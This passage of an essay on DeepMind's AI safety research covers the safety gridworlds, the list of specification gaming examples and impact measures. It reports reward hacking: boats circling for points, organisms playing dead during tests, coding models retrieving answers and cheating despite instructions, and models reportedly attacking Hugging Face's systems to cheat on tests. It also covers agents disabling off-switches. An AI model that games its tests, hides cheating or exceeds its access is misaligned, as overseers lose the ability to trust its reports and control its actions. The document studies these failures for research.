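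On the off-switch grid, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow went straight for the goal, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But the result depended on a programming detail. The interruption replaces the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall, and the team had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the move it actually made. Otherwise, Rainbow would have lowered its estimate of the value of moving left, and interruptions would have affected what it learned.

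The whisky grid favours the opposite kind of algorithm. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank it because Q-learning values each state as if the agent could follow the best policy from there. After drinking, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold. When the team replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. So the property that makes Q-learning safe to interrupt also means that its value estimates leave out damage to the agent's future behaviour. The theory already implied both results, but having them side by side in running code is useful.

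In the lava world, the agents trained on one layout and then faced another where the safe crossing had moved by one cell. Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40, and one that stood still for the whole episode would score −100. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

Both algorithms learned to cross the island, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. On the friend-or-foe grid, A2C did almost as well as possible. Rainbow made itself unpredictable to its opponent by walking into a wall until a random exploratory move took it to a box. This stopped working late in training, when random moves had become rare.

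### Are the specification problems unfair?

Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the poor results unsurprising in their announcement, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, because nobody had designed these agents to solve such problems. An obvious objection is that an agent has no way to know the bucket is bad. For all it can tell, the bucket might be a sprinkler that waters every tomato at once. An agent that maximises the reward it receives has done what its designers told it to, so it seems unfair to judge it by a function it never observes.

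The team anticipated this objection in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They replied that designers will make the same kinds of mistake in real systems, so agents need to follow the spirit of an objective and not just the letter. They also thought a solution was possible. For example, an agent that generally prefers reversible actions would keep the box out of the corner, and an agent that had learned from human feedback on other tasks might work out that people don't want it to disable off-switches. However, the agent shouldn't get feedback on the test grid, because then it could pass without having learned anything general.

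This is a good defence of the problems, but it limits what the scores mean. An agent that optimises only visible reward is bound to fail on the tomato grid, so we learn little about A2C or Rainbow in particular from their failure there. The test becomes informative when researchers give the agent something beyond the reward, but a good score may then only reflect how much they told it. Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer of safety research, similarly noted in 2018 that it is easy to fake a pass by giving the agent information it shouldn't have. The objection is weaker for the absent-supervisor grid, because the agent can experience the punishment in half of its episodes.

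### Language models on the same grids

Language models start with some information about what people want, so the specification problems are less unfair to them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented all nine grids as text to four models, without explaining the goals or the rewards. In the boat race, with episodes of 50 steps, Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred that it should sail laps and had an average performance of 48. GPT-5-mini averaged 13. In one episode it kept moving on and off a single arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

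GPT-5-mini also collected less visible reward than the Qwen model (9 points versus 24), so it was playing badly as well as exploiting a loophole. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its performance from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved with no instructions.

Some good scores were accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the off-switch grid because it misread the letter I, which marks the interruption cell, as an item to collect. It moved into the cell, got stuck there, and inferred that it had picked up the item.

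Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward from four of the grids. Before training, the models scored badly on both measures. After training on the boat race, the two largest earned about 22 visible points but scored near zero on performance, much like A2C and Rainbow in 2017. On the absent-supervisor grid, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe strategy but did not prevent it.

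Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models fail because they settle on a strategy before exploring enough. This can't fully explain the failure in the boat race, because laps earn no more visible reward than the loop does. Even a model that discovered laps would gain no visible reward by switching to them.

Gallego tested how little extra information an agent needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned routes through five of the grids, received a one-bit warning for each dangerous step, and then wrote rules for their next attempts. On the side-effects grid, models that saw only the reward typically pushed the box into the corner, which scored 45 on visible reward and 35 on performance. Models that received warnings typically switched within nine attempts to the reversible route, which scores 43 on both measures. The method worked less well for Claude on the absent-supervisor grid,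 where Claude's median performance was 25 out of a possible 41.

These results suggest that very little feedback is enough on grids this simple. But Gallego derived the warnings from the hidden performance function and gave them on the test grids, which is the kind of help DeepMind's team had wanted to rule out. In Gallego's version of the boat race, unlike the original, the "hack" is sailing the wrong way. This earns less visible reward than sailing laps, so it is hard to see why a reward-maximising agent would do it.

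### Who else could have built a test suite?

Many of the ideas came from outside DeepMind. *Concrete Problems* had described four of the eight problems and proposed a toy world with a block and some vases. OpenAI Gym, a public collection of RL environments, already had a few safety tasks on interruption and scalable oversight, though they all used cart-pole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The boat race copied a video-game example that OpenAI had published in 2016. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop the absent-supervisor grid, and the tomato grid came from a suggestion by Toby Ord. The hidden performance function also resembles the "true reward" in the corrupted-reward paper, whose lead author, Tom Everitt, was at ANU.

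DeepMind's team turned these ideas into working code with common rules, gave each grid a performance function, and published the first results. This work didn't require a large company. The agents' neural networks had just two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the *AI Safety Gridworlds* repository is 107 kilobytes. The team used a game engine that DeepMind had recently released, but it isn't hard to program a small grid without one. A few graduate students could probably have built something similar within months, if they had thought it worth doing.

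OpenAI was the most likely substitute, since it had already published the cart-pole tasks and the boat-race example. It released its own suite, *Safety Gym*, in 2019, two years after the gridworlds. The suite's 18 environments combine three kinds of simulated robot, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, and the obstacles change position in every episode. The robots move continuously instead of from cell to cell, so the tasks are much closer to real robotics.

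Safety Gym covers a much narrower range of problems. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that only one of DeepMind's grids measures safe exploration, and they designed the whole of Safety Gym for that problem. Their environments report a cost whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as hitting an obstacle. The algorithm maximises reward while keeping the total cost below a limit:

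$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected cost, and $d$ is the limit. For a self-driving car, the designer would choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm would raise the penalty for collisions until the car met that rate. But the designer still has to specify what counts as unsafe, and the algorithm has access to the cost during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this approach only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that costs can also be learned from people, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks. Either way, Safety Gym would not have replaced DeepMind's specification grids.

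The nonprofit Partnership on AI produced a closer equivalent, a game about side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns points for creating some patterns and removing others. As in the gridworlds, safety is measured separately from reward, in this case by how much the agent disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. A program generates the levels, which are 26 × 26 cells. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that small handmade environments, including DeepMind's, invite "safety by overfitting", where a method works on the test and nowhere else.

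Both suites appeared in late 2019 and cite the gridworlds, so neither is an independent discovery. SafeLife also defines side effects using a framework from Krakovna's work at DeepMind. In the baseline world, the suites might have appeared a little later, or they might have appeared sooner because the gap would have been more obvious. A reasonable guess is that tests for safe exploration and side effects would have arrived one or two years later. The other problems are harder to judge. MIRI's researchers had helped with the absent-supervisor grid, but it isn't clear that they would have turned it into a public test for deep RL agents on their own.

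### Who used the gridworlds

Larks was enthusiastic about the suite and hoped it might one day seem strange for a machine learning paper not to report gridworld results. But after a year, Larks could find only one paper that both cited the suite and used it, plus a blog post by Alex Turner on impact measures. Others saw the release mainly as a statement of problems. One commenter in the forum discussion *DeepMind article AI Safety Gridworlds* thought steps like this were probably necessary for solving alignment but nowhere near sufficient, since the paper offered environments but no algorithm.

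Researchers continued to use the suite, though not on the scale of ImageNet. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tested its method on the island grid. DeepMind researchers added environments in 2019 and 2020, including the rocks-and-diamonds grid from their work on reward tampering. Researchers also used the grids to test side-effect penalties, but soon wanted harder environments for that work. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife instead because the gridworlds offer only a handful of fixed levels, with one immediate side effect in each.

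By 2022 the suite was well known but no longer under development. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed it first among benchmarks for single agents, ahead of Safety Gym. DeepMind last changed the code in May of that year and later archived the repository, leaving the code available but unmaintained. In April 2024 the repository had 593 stars and 117 forks (copies made by other users), which are signs of interest more than use.

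Several programmers have updated or extended the gridworlds. *safe_grid_gym* connects them to OpenAI Gym, and *Safety Gridworlds Gymnasium* rebuilds them for newer software because earlier conversions had become outdated. levitation-opensource's *multiobjective-ai-safety-gridworlds* adds further experiments. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds*, Ghoor and Shock survey several proposed solutions.

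The slow start reduces DeepMind's counterfactual credit, because if hardly anyone used the suite in its first year, releasing it a year later would have made little difference to the field. The 2026 experiments with language models are better evidence of lasting value, because they rely on separating visible reward from hidden performance, which Safety Gym doesn't do. Even so, Çağatan and Zhao or Gallego could have written a few grids of their own without much trouble. DeepMind mainly saved them the work of deciding what to test and gave them results from older agents for comparison.

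## The list of specification gaming examples, 2018–2020

The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* was modeled on a real failure of an OpenAI agent in 2016. By 2018 researchers had described dozens of similar failures, scattered across papers, blog posts and videos. That April Krakovna gathered 30 of them into a public spreadsheet, which she announced on her personal blog in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Two years later she and eight DeepMind colleagues published an article explaining what the examples had in common.

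Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. Krakovna's list included only behaviour that was clearly a hack, and left out solutions that were just poor or surprising. Each entry has a short description and the original source, often with a video and the name of whoever supplied the example. Anyone could submit more examples through an online form. The list had more than three dozen entries by August 2018, when Simonite (2018) wrote about it in Wired. It had about 50 when Krakovna reviewed it for LessWrong, around the end of 2019, and about 60 by April 2020.

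### Where the examples came from

Krakovna estimated in her review that she had spent around ten hours creating and maintaining the list. She credited other people, including Gwern Branwen, Joel Lehman, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, with the hard work of finding and summarising the examples. Her part was to put the examples into a common format, tidy some of the descriptions and decide which ones fitted the definition.

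The spreadsheet's credits support this. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* whose newest example dates from 2021 has 62 entries. Fourteen come from a single paper by Lehman and others, ten credit Branwen, and seven credit people who co-wrote DeepMind's 2020 article. Jan Leike supplied five of those seven, including four from his own experiments with reward models. At least 26 entries describe work from before 2016. The oldest concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a fleet-building game two years in a row. One of its winning strategies was to spend its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships.

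*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) appeared one month before the list and covered programs that generate many candidate solutions, keep the highest-scoring ones and mutate them. None of its authors gave DeepMind as their affiliation. They asked for stories of strange results on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They explained that such stories had mostly spread by word of mouth, because researchers tend to treat a strange result as a bug, fix it and move on.

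Stories that spread this way can be wrong. In one famous story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Branwen, an independent writer, spent years trying to trace the story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. One LessWrong reviewer valued Krakovna's list because, before it existed, they often had to make up an example in conversation and couldn't be sure that anything like it had ever happened.

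At least one entry on the list is doubtful. According to the entry, the AI in the video game Elite Dangerous started crafting overpowered weapons. The programmer who fixed the problem attributed it to a networking bug that made some weapons use another weapon's data, so a railgun might fire like a different gun. Nothing suggests that the AI had learned to exploit the bug, but the entry was still in the copy from 2021 or later.

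### A boat, a block and a hand

In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

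Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, the DeepMind article, treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best, but Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to prevent this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the boat's distance along the course, and pays the agent

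$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, a boat that returns to where it started has earned exactly zero, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners paid out every time and never took anything back. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998, also on the list, had the same problem. It earned reward for approaching its destination and lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles.

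This fix would not have been enough for the boat. In OpenAI's account, the only reward was points for targets, so the designers would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

Another entry concerns a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. If both blocks were 5 cm tall, stacking them would put that face 5 cm above the table, but so would turning the red block upside down. Turning it over was easier, so the agent learned to do that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and that it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

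In the 2017 work on human preferences, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had no handwritten reward. The DeepMind article uses this case to show that agents can also game a learned reward.

The spreadsheet describes the hand as pretending to grasp to trick the evaluator. A commenter on Krakovna's blog objected to words like "gaming" and "hack" because they suggest that the system knows what the user wants and decides to ignore it (the comment is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*). The criticism is fair for the hand, since training would have reinforced any position that people liked, whether or not the agent represented their intentions.

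### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Krakovna wrote in her review that the examples had helped her distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has chosen the wrong reward function, as in the boat race. In reward tampering, the reward function is implemented incorrectly, or is part of the environment that the agent can affect. Her example of tampering was an agent that found a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert. The game failed to move on to the next round, the platforms started blinking, and the agent collected close to a million points.

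She knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the reward channel itself, and thought this was probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. One entry on the list comes close. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to them, had to make a program's output match a file of correct answers. It found a change that deleted the file and produced no output.

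The 2020 article instead puts simulator bugs in a category of their own, in which the designer has made a false assumption about the environment. For example, a simulated robot was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same kind of failure could happen outside simulations, in a traffic management system whose designers wrongly assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

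They use "tampering" only for changes to the objective itself, whether it is stored in a computer or in a person's head. The traffic system could raise its score by giving good directions, or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging changes the preferences that the system is supposed to satisfy. DeepMind had already analysed this problem formally using causal diagrams.

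To somebody developing learning algorithms, gaming is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find solutions nobody thought of. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was also unexpected, and Krakovna and colleagues say in the article that there is no objective way to distinguish such moves from flipping the Lego block. They expected accurate specification to matter more as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss.

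### Were the examples obvious?

One LessWrong reviewer enjoyed the list but declined to rate it as important, because it seemed obvious that AI systems would behave this way and the reviewer couldn't see why anyone needed convincing. Safety engineers reacted similarly in *AI and safety*, a mailing-list discussion from November 2018. Matthew Squair recalled an older principle, which he thought came from Nancy Leveson's *Safeware*, that engineers should judge safety against what people want because a specification can always be wrong. Another participant observed that the AI systems on the list had followed every rule they were given.

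Krakovna argues in her review that people who see one example tend to suggest a way to close that particular loophole, whereas seeing fifty makes it clearer that closing loopholes one at a time won't work as a general method. A single example can also look obvious in hindsight, which is much less true of fifty. Lehman and colleagues made a related point about hindsight bias, asking readers to keep in mind that the original experimenters had been surprised.

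Suppose a task has 50 loopholes and its designer has a 90% chance of spotting each one in advance. The chance of spotting them all is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The list is good evidence that loopholes are varied and hard to foresee, but most of its entries come from different tasks, so it can't show that real tasks are like this one. It also can't show how common loopholes are, because it leaves out the many agents that did what their designers wanted.

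The entry that best supports Krakovna's argument describes a failed attempt to close a loophole. A researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and play dead during it. He then randomised the test's inputs to make them harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test.

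### Who used the list

The list took only ten hours of work, but it spread quickly. Wired and the gaming site Kotaku covered it, the weblog kottke.org linked to it in *How AI Agents Cheat*, and Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) called it a master list of scholarly references. Krakovna said the attention brought in new submissions.

Safety researchers liked the list too. When LessWrong's users voted on the site's best posts of 2018, it came ninth among 20 posts about AI. The ranking is imprecise because, according to *2018 Review*, only 59 of 430 eligible people voted, and a typical post received 17 votes. Reviewers mostly said they used the list to explain AI risk to others, while Krakovna used it for both outreach and research.

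The list also reached at least one policy document, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University. The brief defines specification gaming and refers readers to Krakovna's blog for more examples. Its own examples cite OpenAI and Lehman et al. directly, so Rudner and Toner could have written nearly the same brief without the list. The series it belongs to owes more to DeepMind's wider framework, or at least closely resembles it, since both sort safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance.

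There is less evidence that the 2020 article, *Specification gaming*, reached its intended audience. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, a commenter quotes one of its authors as saying that they had wanted a framing that made sense to both reinforcement learning and safety researchers, but hadn't received much feedback.

### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers now usually call this behaviour reward hacking, the term used in *Concrete Problems*, and it has become a serious problem in language models that write software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, collects the recent evidence. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used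 an AI auditor to check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working it out.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. They had earlier spent over two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI removed their access and continued the training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system.

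These cases fit the 2020 article's prediction that better systems would find more intricate loopholes. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, with exceptions for GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same, with exceptions for Claude models, while a third study, SpecBench, found the opposite. The commenter's objection to the word "gaming" is also weaker now, because some models mention in their written reasoning that they were told not to cheat and then cheat anyway.

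Most of the newer findings would have happened without DeepMind's list, because they come from laboratories and evaluators that caught models cheating in their own training runs and tests. Rogero cites the 2020 article, but only for a short history that retells the boat, the hand and the sliding robot. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) introduced the subject with OpenAI's boat race alone. A few recent LessWrong posts about language models do link to the list, including one from July 2026 about models that obeyed orders to give electric shocks.

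Jonathan Uesato, second author on DeepMind's article, also co-wrote a 2025 study at Anthropic in which a model that learned to hack its rewards became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed reduced these side effects. Uesato's earlier work may have influenced the study, but shared authorship doesn't show that it did.

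### Did the list need DeepMind?

The examples and several collections of them existed before the list. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had posted *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, which includes the bicycle and a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. He wrote a second post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, about Lehman's paper, and later added a note pointing readers to Krakovna's "centralized list". Another collection, AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions*, is marked as highly incomplete. The AI Incident Database, a general catalogue of AI failures, also has a record of the boat race.

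None of these people had combined the lists, but two of the main sources, Lehman's paper and a blog post by Irpan, had appeared only in February and March 2018, so anyone else had very little time to do it before Krakovna published. Once she had, there was little reason to try. Without her, somebody would probably have made a similar list within a year or two, though perhaps not one that stayed up to date.

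Krakovna thought people adopted the list because it was fun, standardised, comprehensive, up to date and open to contributions. She added the common format and the upkeep to what earlier collections had done. A later version separates each description into the intended goal, the actual behaviour and the misspecified goal. The spreadsheet also links to a companion list of systems that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The work took judgement and some patience, but no computing power or engineers.

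If Krakovna had worked at a university or a nonprofit, she would most likely have published much the same list at about the same time. She had been writing about AI safety for the Future of Life Institute before DeepMind hired her, and she put the list on a personal blog. DeepMind's name probably helped with publicity, since Wired and Kotaku both introduced her by her job there, though Hackaday called her just "Victoria". Her colleagues also contributed examples. DeepMind's counterfactual credit for the list is still close to zero, although Krakovna herself deserves a good deal of credit.

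DeepMind deserves more credit for the 2020 article, which had nine DeepMind authors and custom illustrations and appeared on the company's website. The article's distinction between bad rewards, false assumptions and tampering built on the team's other research, and another group might have taken a year or two longer to explain the problem as clearly. But *Concrete Problems* made the central argument in 2016, and OpenAI had already published the example that people remember best.

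## Impact measures, 2018–2020

An impact measure is a penalty for changes an agent makes to its environment. The agent's software calculates the penalty automatically, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone. DeepMind published an impact measure in June 2018. Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, published a similar one about three months later, and DeepMind and Turner then borrowed from each other's work.

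Krakovna, in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent doesn't need for its objective. A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase in its path, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

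$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent reaches, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ is the size of the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. The box-carrying robot earned 0.2 more by going through the vase than by going around it, so any penalty above 0.2 makes it go around. A penalty just above 0.2 would not stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette worth 10.

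### Choosing a baseline

An obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the problem with it. The agent has to reach a goal in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. When the person eats the sushi, the world moves further from its starting state, and the agent incurs a penalty for a change it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

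The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem. In a second example, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so every step the vase stays whole counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. If the penalty is 0.5 points a step and 18 steps remain, the agent loses 9 points by keeping the vase safe. It can instead collect its 50 points, put the vase back on the belt and let it break, which returns the world to the baseline and stops the penalty. This is called offsetting. In a later episode of AXRP (2021), with Turner as the guest, host Daniel Filan gives the grimmer example of an agent that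 cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

Turner's solution was the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, a whole vase is the new default, and the agent has nothing to undo. But comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the default. So the software has to simulate what would happen next in both cases if the agent did nothing more, and compare the two futures.

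### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But every irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has already broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

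- $S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of them.
- $s_t$ is the present state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state.
- $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. If the quickest route takes $N$ steps, it equals $\gamma_r^N$, where the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If there is no route, it is 0.
- The maximum with 0 means that losses of reachability count and gains don't.

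Suppose a robot can be on the near or far side of a room and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four possible states. The robot starts on the near side with the vase whole, and this starting state is also the inaction baseline. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is 1 for any state the robot can get to and 0 for the rest.

| State | From the baseline | After going around the vase | After breaking it |
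| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near side, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Far side, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Near side, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far side, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty $d_{RR}$ | – | 0 | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 |

If the penalty applies once, when the robot arrives, any $\beta$ above 0.4 makes the longer route better. With a discount factor below 1, the penalty also covers repairable damage. If mending the vase takes 20 steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the intact state has a reachability of about 0.82 instead of 1, so the robot is still penalized for breaking the vase.

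The penalty increases with the amount of damage, but less than one might expect. With two vases, there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 0.5^k$, so breaking a hundred vases incurs only about twice the penalty of breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which might help.

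They tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures on the two conveyor belts and on the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The results for relative reachability with discounting were:

| Environment | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the sushi away | Safe | Safe |
| Vase on a belt | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
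| Box puzzle | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Agents penalized for how hard it was to return to the baseline failed the box puzzle with every baseline. Any push leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box, so it cannot get back to the starting state even if it pushes the box in the safer direction.

These tests make the method look somewhat better than it is. The software had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty in each environment and kept the value that scored best on the hidden performance function. Designers would have less need for an impact measure if they could measure that function.

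### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

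$R$ is the ordinary reward and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The denominator puts the penalty on a standard scale, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

An agent might have three auxiliary goals worth 4, 5 and 1 if it does nothing, and 4, 2 and 2 if it takes a certain action. The action changes the values by 0, 3 and 1. The penalty is the sum of these changes divided by the total value if the agent does nothing, or 4/10 = 0.4. Turner's experiments multiply the penalty by a default $\lambda$ of 0.67, so the agent loses about 0.27 points.

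Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state, namely reaching it. However, it penalises only losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals, while AUP also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at what they want it to do, in order to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. If an agent expects somebody to switch it off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues later confirmed this effect with the inaction baseline, but pointed out that penalising gains can also impede useful changes.

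Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds, which tested whether an agent would avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so the comparison is better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with goals.

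Five auxiliary goals were enough for the AUP agent to protect the crate, which is surprising because the goals were generated at random and the agent had no information about crates or people. A version of AUP that used less computation and didn't simulate the future failed the off-switch test, because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

### Testing AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife, a suite based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, while gridworlds have dozens. In December 2019 Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in such large environments. Six months later, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli reported results in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

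The experiments used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building patterns, easy version | Higher than PPO's | 28% |
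| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns, with more to disturb | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The penalty was real progress because it reduced side effects in every task without any description of what the agent should protect. But a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the three static tasks, though it earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, the cruder method usually earned no reward. Adding more auxiliary goals didn't help as it had in the gridworlds, and Turner and his co-authors couldn't explain why. When they raised the penalty too far, the agent stopped moving.

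### Future tasks and an open door

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to capture what people mean by impact. In October 2020, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave a reason for it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it.

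The method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. On its own, this reward would make the agent take the sushi away from the person, because some future task might need sushi. The method therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If nothing happens by chance, the additional reward is

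$$\beta D \sum_i F(i) \, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which takes the agent $n_i$ steps and the reference agent $n'_i$ steps. The power of $\gamma$ is the reward the agent receives for that task before weighting. $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1 - \gamma$ otherwise. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reference agent that needs four steps, our agent gets 0.9⁴ = 0.66 whether it needs two steps or four. If its side effects have raised its own count to six steps, it gets 0.53, and if it can no longer do the task, it gets nothing. The reference agent can't complete any task that needs the eaten sushi, so our agent gets nothing for those tasks either way and has no reason to save the sushi.

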